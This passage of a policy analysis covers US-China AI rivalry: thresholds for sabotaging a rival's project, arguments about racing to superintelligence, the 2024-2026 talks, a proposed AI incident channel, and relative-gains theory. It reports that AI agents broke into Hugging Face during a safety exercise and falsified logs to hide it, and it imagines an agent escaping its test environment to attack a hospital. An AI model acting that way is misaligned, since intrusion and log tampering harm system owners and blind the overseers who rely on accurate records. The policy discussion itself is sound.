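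Using the average of each range does not solve the problem, because p and q are probably linked. A project close to success is likely to have better defences. For example, there might be two equally likely cases, one where p is 80 percent and q is 20 percent, and one where the figures are reversed. Both p and q average 50 percent, which gives an expected benefit of 0.5 × 0.5 × 100, or 25. But the expected benefit in each case is actually 0.8 × 0.2 × 100, or 16. If an attack is worthwhile only when the expected benefit exceeds 20, a planner who used the averages would attack and be wrong in both cases.

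This problem gets worse over time. Early in a project, an attack may have an even chance of working, but there is little evidence that the project is dangerous. Later, p may rise to 60 percent while better defences cut q to 15 percent. At a cost of 10, the threshold is then about 67 percent, so an attack is no longer worthwhile even though the danger is greater. A government that foresees this will be tempted to attack early, when it is most likely to be mistaken.

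The formula also assumes that a successful attack removes the loss permanently. A six-month delay is enough for Delaney's purposes but may only postpone the loss. If the rival rebuilds and the delay is worth 20 instead of 100, the threshold in the original example rises from 20 to 100 percent. Sabotage makes more sense as a way to gain time for an agreement than to end a project, but an attack could also destroy any willingness to agree.

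### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

If one state might sabotage a rival's project, the rival might race to finish before anyone can stop it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons people give for such a race are also reasons not to run it. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, without claiming they are true, and find that three dangers follow.

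- A rival that shares the assumptions will see the project as a threat to its existence and may attack it. The racing state can avoid this only if the rival does not understand what is at stake, does not know about the project or believes it can win. The first contradicts the assumptions, secrecy is probably impossible at such a scale, and the last means that victory is uncertain.
- A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities grew very fast, which is when control is hardest, and a race leaves less time to work on it.
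- A system that gives a state power over other states gives whoever runs it power at home. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this, particularly if the government had built the system quickly and in secret.

They conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint to racing, and would race only if they expected others to race. Restraint requires some way for states to check that the others are holding back.

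Advocates of an American lead reply that others will not hold back. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that those with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. In October 2024, Dario Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". On this view, a race is coming anyway, trusting an authoritarian rival would be naive, and the safest course is for democracies to win. A large lead might also help with safety, because a state two years ahead could spend one year making its system controllable and still finish first.

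That is a good answer to the danger of losing control, provided the leader does slow down. It does much less to reduce the danger of attack, because a rival that sees the leader's lead growing has more reason to intervene. Katzke and Futerman criticise the race to superintelligence, and they acknowledge that a state can lead in chips and commercial AI without a crash programme to build it. Much of what American officials want from AI does not require that race.

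Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House and RAND collection, offers a different argument for speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when states misjudge their rivals' progress, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Her argument depends on openness, because a fast race in secret would shorten that period but leave states even less sure of their rivals' progress. Miles Brundage, who also contributed, thinks competition already pushes companies to cut corners on safety and would push states to do the same.

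### How the danger changes in four phases

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, considers what rivals might do as AGI approaches. It distinguishes four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. The threshold for a preventive attack suggests how the temptation to sabotage would change from one phase to the next.

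While both countries are still pursuing AGI, p is low and hard to estimate, and destroying one laboratory leaves others to continue the work. Spying is more useful than sabotage at this stage. The temptation to sabotage is probably greatest when one country is close to succeeding, because the danger looks near and an attack could still prevent it.

A preventive attack may not be too late once one country has AGI, because CNAS argues that AGI does not automatically bring dominance. A state must still turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and some of those efforts may fail. The longer this takes, the more time the other country has to attack or to catch up peacefully. Once both have AGI, there is no monopoly to prevent, so the motive for sabotage weakens, but two countries now have systems they could misuse or lose control of.

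CNAS warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved. A government could then think its rival was about to reach AGI when the rival was years away or already had it. In an earlier commentary (2025), CNAS urged humility on advocates of a crash programme or military pre-emption, because nobody knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do.

The August report also considers how a trailing state might sabotage the leader's systems, by cyberattack or physical infiltration. TechRadar quotes it as calling missiles and bombs the "final option" and saying they carry the greatest risk of escalation. Jacob Stokes, the report's lead author, is a former White House official. He and CNAS recommend that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China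 develops AGI first. They also recommend a diplomatic channel with China that covers AGI.

Chinese state media took the report as a threat. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?* called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and suggested that Stokes's ideas might enter American policy. The newspaper and TechRadar's headline both made the report sound more supportive of bombing than its recommendations are. But Beijing has no reliable way to tell an exercise that explores an option from one that prepares to use it. If it responds by hiding and protecting its data centres, Americans will know less about what happens inside them and may fear them more.

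*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States better able to withstand a rival's lead or an attack. It draws on the Cold War, when developments that made the superpowers more secure helped to stabilise their rivalry. Fearon similarly suggests making nuclear forces harder to destroy. Such measures reduce what a state stands to lose if its rival gets AGI first. If the loss in the original example falls from 100 to 25, the threshold for an attack rises from 20 to 80 percent. Protecting AI facilities also makes sabotage less likely to work, which raises the other side's threshold. Neither measure would help much against a superintelligence as overwhelming as the one Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear, but both would make it easier for an unsure government to wait.

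## The US-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

When CNAS recommended a diplomatic channel with China on AGI in August 2026, the US and Chinese governments had spent almost three years on a more modest idea, an emergency line for accidents and attacks involving AI. They had held one official round of talks on AI and agreed on one commitment about nuclear weapons. In the next three months, their presidents met twice. They agreed to set up a regular dialogue and an incident channel. According to Treasury Secretary Bessent, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

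### Geneva and Peru

Presidents Biden and Xi authorised the first talks when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting a communication line for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times, and a large American delegation went to Geneva in May 2024 with high hopes. Sun (2026) writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that the delegates discussed the risks of AI, its global governance and other shared concerns.

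The meeting disappointed the Americans because the Chinese delegates cared more about export controls than about runaway AI. Sun nevertheless credits the meeting with making AI a standing item in talks between the governments. That seems generous, since they held no second round for more than two years.

Biden and Xi got further on a narrower subject in Peru in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much broader promise because command and control also includes the radars and satellites that detect an attack and the networks that carry orders. Under the narrower commitment, an army may use AI to search satellite images for missile launches as long as a person decides whether to fire back. That safeguard is weaker if the person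 has ten minutes to decide and little information besides the AI's warning. The commitment also came without inspections, so each government has to trust the other to keep it.

Jake Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. He found them far more laissez-faire about AI and not particularly interested.

### What changed Washington's mind

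The administration changed course in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of the Mythos 5 model that the Commerce Department restricted in June. Officials and people in the industry saw Mythos Preview as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and healthcare systems. The Los Angeles Times reports that alarm in Washington and Beijing led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before President Trump visited Beijing in May.

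In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also think Mythos changed the administration's approach. They say this change led to an executive order that strengthened government oversight of frontier models. They found that Mythos worried Chinese specialists too. Beijing was already preparing for AI emergencies. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has recently spoken of "technological loss of control".

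In Geneva the Americans had asked the Chinese to worry about systems that did not exist yet. Now there was Mythos, and later estimates that Chinese models were four to eight months behind the American frontier suggest that others would soon have something similar. But the alarm did not persuade everyone in Washington to support talks. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in May that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race.

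Both governments had reason to keep powerful AI models from criminals and terrorists, who could use them to attack either country. After the May summit, Bessent said the two sides would discuss a "protocol" to keep such models away from non-state actors. Trump said the leaders had talked about guardrails, possibly including some against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. However, a strict protocol would probably require more of China, because its leading companies release open-weight models.

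AI agents then broke into real systems without anyone ordering an attack. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. The two presidents had agreed to talk in May, before the Hugging Face attack, but the attack gave their officials a concrete example of what an emergency line might be for.

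Chinese state media and commentators said instead that Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July (Asia Times, 2026). Trump had agreed to the dialogue two months before the conference, which weakens this explanation.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Bessent announced the intergovernmental dialogue on AI first, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed it on 19 May. Its spokesman said the two countries should work together to develop AI and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

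Bessent had expected discussion of the protocol to begin within four to eight weeks, or by about the middle of July. On 21 July Reuters reported that the talks would happen in September instead. They would be the first on AI under Trump (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Bessent would lead the American side, though the agenda was still open (Quartz, 2026).

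Officials eventually discussed AI on the weekend of 19 September, during consultations on trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism. Including AI in the trade talks brought it to senior officials who already met regularly, but AI safety is not the main job of either Bessent or He, and a dispute over tariffs could interrupt work on AI accidents.

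### Two versions of one agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the AI clauses from that list. The Chinese list appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

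| Subject | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
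| Emergencies | They agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | They agree to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Terminology | They agreed to use the term "super intelligence" | No clause |

The wording of the two versions is so close that officials almost certainly negotiated it together. On AI, it commits the two countries only to talk and to set up a channel. Neither version includes the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent had announced in May. The Chinese list adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but does not connect this with AI.

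The disagreement over the name became public. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, and he wrote after the talks that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026) reports that, by the American account, the two countries would use it for "applicable technologies". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" and suggested further exchanges to seek consensus, but it did not promise to adopt the term. Some of America's partners haven't adopted it either. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that a declaration on AI supply chains, which the United States signed with nine partners in November, has a footnote saying that some signers call the technology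 artificial intelligence.

The name "SI" is harmless as long as Washington uses it for AI in general. But if someone later read "SI incidents" in the older sense of superintelligence, the channel would exclude the kind of agents that attacked Hugging Face.

By September the two countries had partly swapped the positions they took in Geneva. Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Xi may still not worry more than American officials do, because China gives up little by promising human control if American companies are closer to building systems that might escape it.

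### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations before the November meeting with a speech on 10 November. He said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

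Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The public record of what they agreed about military AI is thin:

- Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control, according to Rediff (2026). These are Xi's proposals in general terms, and the quoted words do not mention weapons or say that Trump agreed.
- Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.
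- Trump spoke more broadly of "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", writes Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. The account of its terms therefore depends on Bessent's memory and choice of words. He has a motive to present the meeting as a success, and he made his exaggerated claim about Chinese models and cyberattacks in the same interview. But Xi's published words are compatible with his account, and Beijing could easily have denied a complete invention. The two presidents most likely agreed on something about human control without settling its limits.

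Bessent described the agreement in three ways that don't mean the same thing. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the AI makes, that the AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. If a general sends a swarm of drones into battle and the drones choose their own targets, that meets the third description, because a human launched the operation, but not the first, because no human took part in choosing each target. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

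The Peru commitment was clearer because it concerned one decision that very few people can make. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without defined limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He said the Chinese army wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies, and each human check takes time. The United States is also expanding its use of AI weapons. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Nothing in Bessent's description would necessarily stop either country's programme.

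### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an agent that a Chinese company is training escapes its test environment and breaks into a hospital's network in Ohio. American investigators trace the attack to China and see no difference between this accident and a deliberate attack. With a working channel, events might go like this:

1. The company notices what has happened and reports it to a Chinese regulator.
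2. The regulator decides whether the incident is serious enough to tell Washington.
3. Technical staff in Beijing contact their American counterparts, describe what the agent is doing and explain how to block it.
4. The American staff warn the hospital and ask questions, and both sides review the incident afterwards.

Each step depends on domestic incident reporting. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Karson and Koh agree that such reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but think officials should start setting up the channel now because that will also take time.

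The value of better reporting is easy to show with invented numbers. Suppose American analysts think half of all such intrusions are deliberate. China sends notice of 80 percent of real accidents, and in 10 percent of real attacks it falsely claims an accident. The chance of an attack, given that a notice arrives, is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 11%

If no notice arrives, the chance of an attack is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 82 percent. A notice is very reassuring, but an accident the company concealed now looks more like an attack than it would without the channel. Washington learns much less from the channel if Beijing hears about so few accidents that it can report only 30 percent of them. A notice then lowers the chance of an attack only to 25 percent, and silence raises it only to 56 percent.

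Experts disagree about the threshold for notice. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would probably trigger it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The IAPS definition is closer to Chan's view. It covers a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and so endangers life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response. It excludes gradual problems such as a decline in a model's performance. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face hit a Chinese company, it would meet Triolo's test but might not meet the other two.

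A low threshold would produce many notices, some trivial or embarrassing, while a high one would give the staff little practice before a real crisis. Karson and Koh try to avoid this problem by having the two sides use the channel for routine exchanges between emergencies.

They would also keep the channel voluntary and limit it to technical facts. Officials would not use it to argue about who was responsible, exchange intelligence or discuss how to govern AI. These limits would help protect secrets, because Beijing could explain how to block the agent in Ohio without revealing how the company trained it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Clearly hostile acts by a state would go through other channels. But in the first hours nobody may know whether an incident is hostile, so staff would sometimes have to talk before they knew whether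 the subject was allowed.

IAPS suggests that the State Department staff the American side, with CAISI providing technical knowledge. The State Department already runs the American end of a similar arrangement for nuclear risks. In China, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration. These choices make practical sense, though they would bring together CAISI, which tests "adversary AI", and the Cyberspace Administration, which accused Nvidia of putting back doors in its chips.

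The proposal gives the work to civilians because military contacts break down easily when relations are bad. A call on the two countries' Defense Telephone Link needs 48 hours' notice, far too long for a cyberattack. Calls on the separate Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China left the defence line unused when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

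In a second IAPS proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren nevertheless propose a standing forum modeled on a military arrangement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. American and Chinese officers have met under that agreement since 1998 to discuss how to avoid dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. The forum would agree on definitions of AI incidents, exchange information regularly, set procedures for notice and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists from both military and civilian fields.

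Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides. The maritime talks support this, since they have continued, with interruptions, through decades of poor relations. But China cancelled them after Pelosi's visit and did not resume them until 2024. A similar forum on AI might work well for establishing shared procedures in calm periods, but officials could not count on it in a crisis over Taiwan.

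Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that in September the governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November the channel was still not working, and the governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Neither government has publicly named the agencies that would answer a call.

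### Chips, joint work and a slowdown

Beijing wanted to discuss export controls in Geneva, but neither government's September clauses on AI mention chips. The two sides agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of "non-sensitive" goods in each direction. China's exports under the arrangement include small appliances, toys and holiday decorations. Washington tightened its controls on computing power three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

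The talks also excluded joint development of AI. VOA reports that Trump does not want to share the American lead with China, and experts it interviewed did not expect the governments to discuss technological cooperation. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be the closest the two governments have come to working together on technical matters. Even that could be limited, since a government can describe how it tests its models without letting the other side examine them.

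Neither president has agreed to slow AI down. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November he said he was open to reasonable rules, but not to ones that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Bessent said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead", and told CNBC that the race and the military agreement were "two very different" matters.

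Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work at the National Security Council, thinks the September results may be near the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither country has much reason to accept limits on its progress. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

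On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and its nine partners signed the declaration on supply chains. They promised to protect sensitive technology from "hostile actors" but did not name China. Asked about it the next day, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "exclusive groupings" and said Washington and Beijing were still communicating about the leaders' meeting.

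### After Shenzhen

In the September texts, the two governments promised another exchange on AI in November, but neither seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month. The Korea Times had taken the clause to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If that meeting was the exchange, the governments kept the date but did not hold the technical discussion that specialists had hoped for. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University had told VOA that the most realistic aim was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

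Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In July, Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) reported that Washington was stripping substance from the agenda and treating the summit as a setting for the two presidents to meet. About two weeks before the summit, Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The governments extended their trade truce by two months in September, and it runs out about four weeks after the summit. Bessent leads on both trade and AI, so tariffs may leave him less time for the AI dialogue.

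## What separated cooperation from refusal

In one week of November 2026, Washington tightened its controls on Chinese access to computing power and, by Bessent's account, agreed with Beijing to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither country changed its form of government or its ambitions that week, so those factors can't explain why Washington refused to cooperate on computing power but agreed on military decisions. They also can't explain why American officials described warhead locks to the Soviet Union during the Cold War while keeping up the embargo.

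| Case | Criteria that decision-makers named | What the rule or act turned on | What they refused or shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety and the Soviet Union | Control for the locks, capability for the embargo | How much an explanation would give away, and the military use of the goods | Shared the idea of the lock and measured explosions together; refused many advanced goods and a seismograph |
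| Chips and computing power | Capability, intent and conduct | The chip's power, and where the user or its parent has its headquarters | Refused the best chips and most large-scale rental; allowed the H200 under licence |
| Use of American frontier models | Capability, intent and control in the June order; regime and intent in Anthropic's rule | The user's nationality in the June order; majority ownership in Anthropic's rule | Refused foreigners two models for up to 18 days; still refuses Claude to companies with majority Chinese owners |
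| DeepSeek and other Chinese models | Regime in some of the bans; capability and control in the American tests | Mostly whether the user worked for a government | Refused the models on official devices; left private downloads alone |
| China's view of American AI | Intent and conduct | Official approval of each purchase, and fear of dependence | Discouraged most purchases of Nvidia's chips; kept exporting critical minerals |
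| The sabotage proposal | Capability and control | How close the rival seems to superintelligence | Would deny the rival a monopoly by force if necessary; no government has adopted it |
| The US-China talks | Control | Whether each side could keep a promise without giving up technology | Shared promises of human control and a plan for an incident channel; left out chips, joint development and a slowdown |

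When governments cooperated, they mostly gave control as the reason, and what they shared added little to the other side's power. But worry about control was not enough to make them cooperate, and it was not always necessary. American officials had reason to fear an unauthorised Chinese launch as well as a Soviet one, yet they withheld the modern locks from China. Washington licensed the H200 for China because officials thought the American lead could survive the sale, and they did not claim that the chip would make Chinese AI safer.

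The second and third columns often differ. Officials talked about China's intent and conduct, then based their rules on a company's headquarters or a chip's speed, which exporters can look up, unlike intent. The main exception is the Emirati company G42, which won access by changing its conduct.

Seven cases can't prove a rule, especially when Washington made most of the decisions. In the last row, the two governments promised only what they already intended to do, so their cooperation doesn't show that either would accept a real sacrifice.

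### Why a rival's larger gain can stop a deal

Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, argued that states turn down profitable deals when a partner would profit more. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, cites Kenneth Waltz's warning that a state with two-thirds of the gains might use the surplus to damage or destroy the other. Grieco put the worry into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

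Suppose a deal would bring the United States 10 and China 14, and let k be the weight Washington puts on the gap between China's gain and its own. The deal is then worth 10 − 4k to Washington. If k is 1, the deal is worth 6 and Washington accepts. If k is above 2.5, the deal's value is negative and Washington refuses, even though it would have gained 10.

Grieco calls states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they fear others will pull ahead. He doesn't assume that they all want to dominate. He compares k to a term in Lewis Richardson's arms race model that measures how strongly one state feels it must match another's weapons.

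Grieco also discusses side payments, which can close a gap. If China could hand over 2 of its 14, each side would gain 12 and k would no longer matter. European governments did something like this when they gave Italy and Ireland special subsidies for joining the European Monetary System. Side payments are harder to use with AI chips, because a payment in dollars does not cancel a gain in military computing power.

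Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that Grieco's formula doesn't always agree with his argument. Grieco wrote that a state will decline a deal if its partner gains more. But if a state gains 25, its partner gains 60, and k, the weight given to the gap between them, is 0.7, then under the formula the deal is worth 0.5 to the state (25 − 0.7 × 35), so it should accept. Lieshout's more important objection is that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state may resent an ally that gains far more from an alliance but still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy.

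The formula in effect sets the value of having no deal at zero. If Washington expected to lose 5 without a deal, perhaps because it might mistake an accident for an attack, it would accept the same unequal deal until k reached 3.75. If it valued its present position at 6, it would refuse once k passed 1. This may explain much of the difference between the locks and the chips, since American officials didn't want a Soviet officer to be able to fire a missile without orders but were fairly happy for China to be short of chips.

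### When the gap becomes dangerous

In Robert Powell's 1991 model, states want only their own gains, but they can later use force. If the losses from fighting would be small enough, the side that gained more can use its advantage to take what the other has, so even a state that cares only about itself has to watch the gap in gains. If the losses would be too great, the gap stops mattering and the two can cooperate. On this view k, the weight a state gives to the gap, depends on circumstances and on what the two sides are exchanging.

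Suppose the United States would lose 5 units for each unit of extra gain that China turned into force. If the chance of China doing so is 10 percent, k is 0.5 and the deal in the earlier example is worth 8. At 60 percent, k is 3 and the deal is worth −2. Officials can easily imagine how an army would use a large stock of chips, but they would find it much harder to say how it would use a notice that an AI agent had escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai.

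Powell's argument also suggests that nuclear weapons should make American officials less worried about the gap, since war between the two countries would be ruinous. But the officials still seem worried, judging by their controls. They may expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence, or fear cyberattacks and economic pressure, which China could use without starting a war.

Duncan Snidal, also writing in 1991, argued that the gap matters less when there are more states. Two countries that make a deal both gain on everyone outside it, which partly makes up for an unequal split between them. Suppose Washington gives China 90 percent of the weight when it compares gains and gives all other countries together 10 percent. The others gain nothing from the deal, so the weighted gap is

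0.9 × (14 − 10) + 0.1 × (0 − 10) = 2.6

Washington now refuses only when k exceeds about 3.8, instead of 2.5. If it gave the outsiders as much weight as China, the weighted gap would be −3 and it would accept at any k. American officials seem closer to putting 90 percent of the weight on China, which would make Snidal's effect rather small in this rivalry.

An EU-funded researcher, whose project is listed on CORDIS, argues that Snidal's conclusion fails for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they took part. Much AI safety work is a public good. If the outsiders also gained 10 from a safer technology, the United States would gain no advantage over them, and its threshold would fall back to about 2.8.

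Strong concern about the gap between the two sides' gains may delay an agreement without ruling it out. *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス* ("Relative Gains and the Dynamics of International Negotiation"; Ebina, 2022) models governments that choose who will bargain for them. In the model, repeated talks can eventually reach a result that neither side could improve without hurting the other, however much the governments care about the gap. But when they care a great deal, progress is slower and they have less incentive to keep renegotiating.

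A refusal is also weak evidence that a government cared about the gap. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a one-time game between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth. Both countries end up sabotaging each other, because each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Reducing the gap would not help them much, since they would need some assurance about what the other was doing.

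### Which safety research rivals could share

One way to apply Powell's condition to safety research is to ask what a partner could do with the results. Bucknall and colleagues come close to doing this when they rate four research areas against the four dangers of cooperation they identify.

| Research area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives a malicious partner an opening |
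|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to confirm claims about AI systems or data centres | Unlikely, though some mathematical proofs may reveal new properties of a system | Avoidable if both sides confirm only what they already know | Possible if inspectors enter data centres or designers discuss chips | A hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and best practices | Unlikely, because they record existing knowledge | Very little | Avoidable if the parties stay away from sensitive subjects | Not directly, though a state can steer a standard to suit itself |
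| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Possible, because the same tools have many uses | Less likely if partners can see each other's work on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Considerable, through misuse of computing power or planted back doors |
| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Only indirectly, if developers chase high scores | Possible if testers share ways to get the most out of a model | Likely for cyberattacks, unlikely for bias | Small for a shared set of questions, larger if testers get access to models |

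Verification and protocols suit cooperation best because both can deal with things the parties already know. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. They suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders who find faults, which would make hidden flaws easier to catch. They still expect problems with secrecy, since an inspector who counts chips may also see how the building is guarded.

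Protocols are safer still if the parties agree on outcomes and leave the methods to each country. For example, they could define an AI incident or set the level of risk at which a developer must act. But countries can also exploit protocols for political advantage. Bucknall and colleagues regard such abuse as exceptional, but they mention Chinese firms that promoted favourable telecommunications standards at an international body. China could then apply those standards to foreign companies at home.

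Cooperating on evaluations is riskier than one might expect of a safety measure. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers try to get its best performance, and what they learn can be useful to anyone. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives a developer who wants that skill a way to measure progress. Exchanging best practices for testing, as Bessent described, is closer to sharing a protocol and carries less risk than testing models together.

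Bucknall and colleagues rank the areas by risk alone and do not try to measure the benefits of each. A protocol could be safe to negotiate because it changes almost nothing, while a riskier joint test might prevent a disaster. They say their ratings are no reason to avoid infrastructure and evaluations altogether. On the whole, their ranking fits the seven cases compared here. For example, the incident channel is a protocol, and the nuclear tests of 1988 were research on verification.

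### Problems that neither country can handle alone

Michael Chase and William Marcellino, two RAND researchers, looked at the dangers themselves in August 2025. As Longterm Wiki's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* sets out, they considered five problems that AGI might create:

- "wonder weapons" that overwhelm a country's defences;
- broad shifts in power between countries;
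- the spread of weapons of mass destruction;
- AI systems that act on their own;
- instability between the two powers.

Chase and Marcellino expect wonder weapons and a change in the balance of power to raise tensions, but they see a shared interest in addressing the other risks. Neither country can deal alone with rogue groups that use AI to design weapons of mass destruction, autonomous agents that set off a crisis, or disruptions that spread from one system to another. Both also want to avoid a war that begins with a misunderstanding. RAND quotes their view that cooperation will take "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort".

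The same AI system can give rival states reason both to cooperate and to refuse. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine a company whose next model could do the work of a million of the best programmers. The Chinese government would see the model as a wonder weapon if the American army had it, but thieves who copied it would be a problem for both governments. The two governments could agree to keep the model from thieves and still disagree completely about whether it should exist.

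A shared interest does not always produce an agreement. The protocol on non-state actors that Bessent announced in May 2026 did not appear in either government's September texts. In Grieco's terms, both countries stood to gain from it, but China would probably have had to give up more because of its open-weight models.

### How officials judge what a rival wants

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives to compare how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an enemy's intentions. The book covers British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. Leaders relied heavily on what they already believed and on vivid personal experience, above all meetings with the other leader. Intelligence agencies relied more on the enemy's armed forces, which they had the staff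 and routines to count. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over several summits, while the agencies kept pointing to Soviet weapons.

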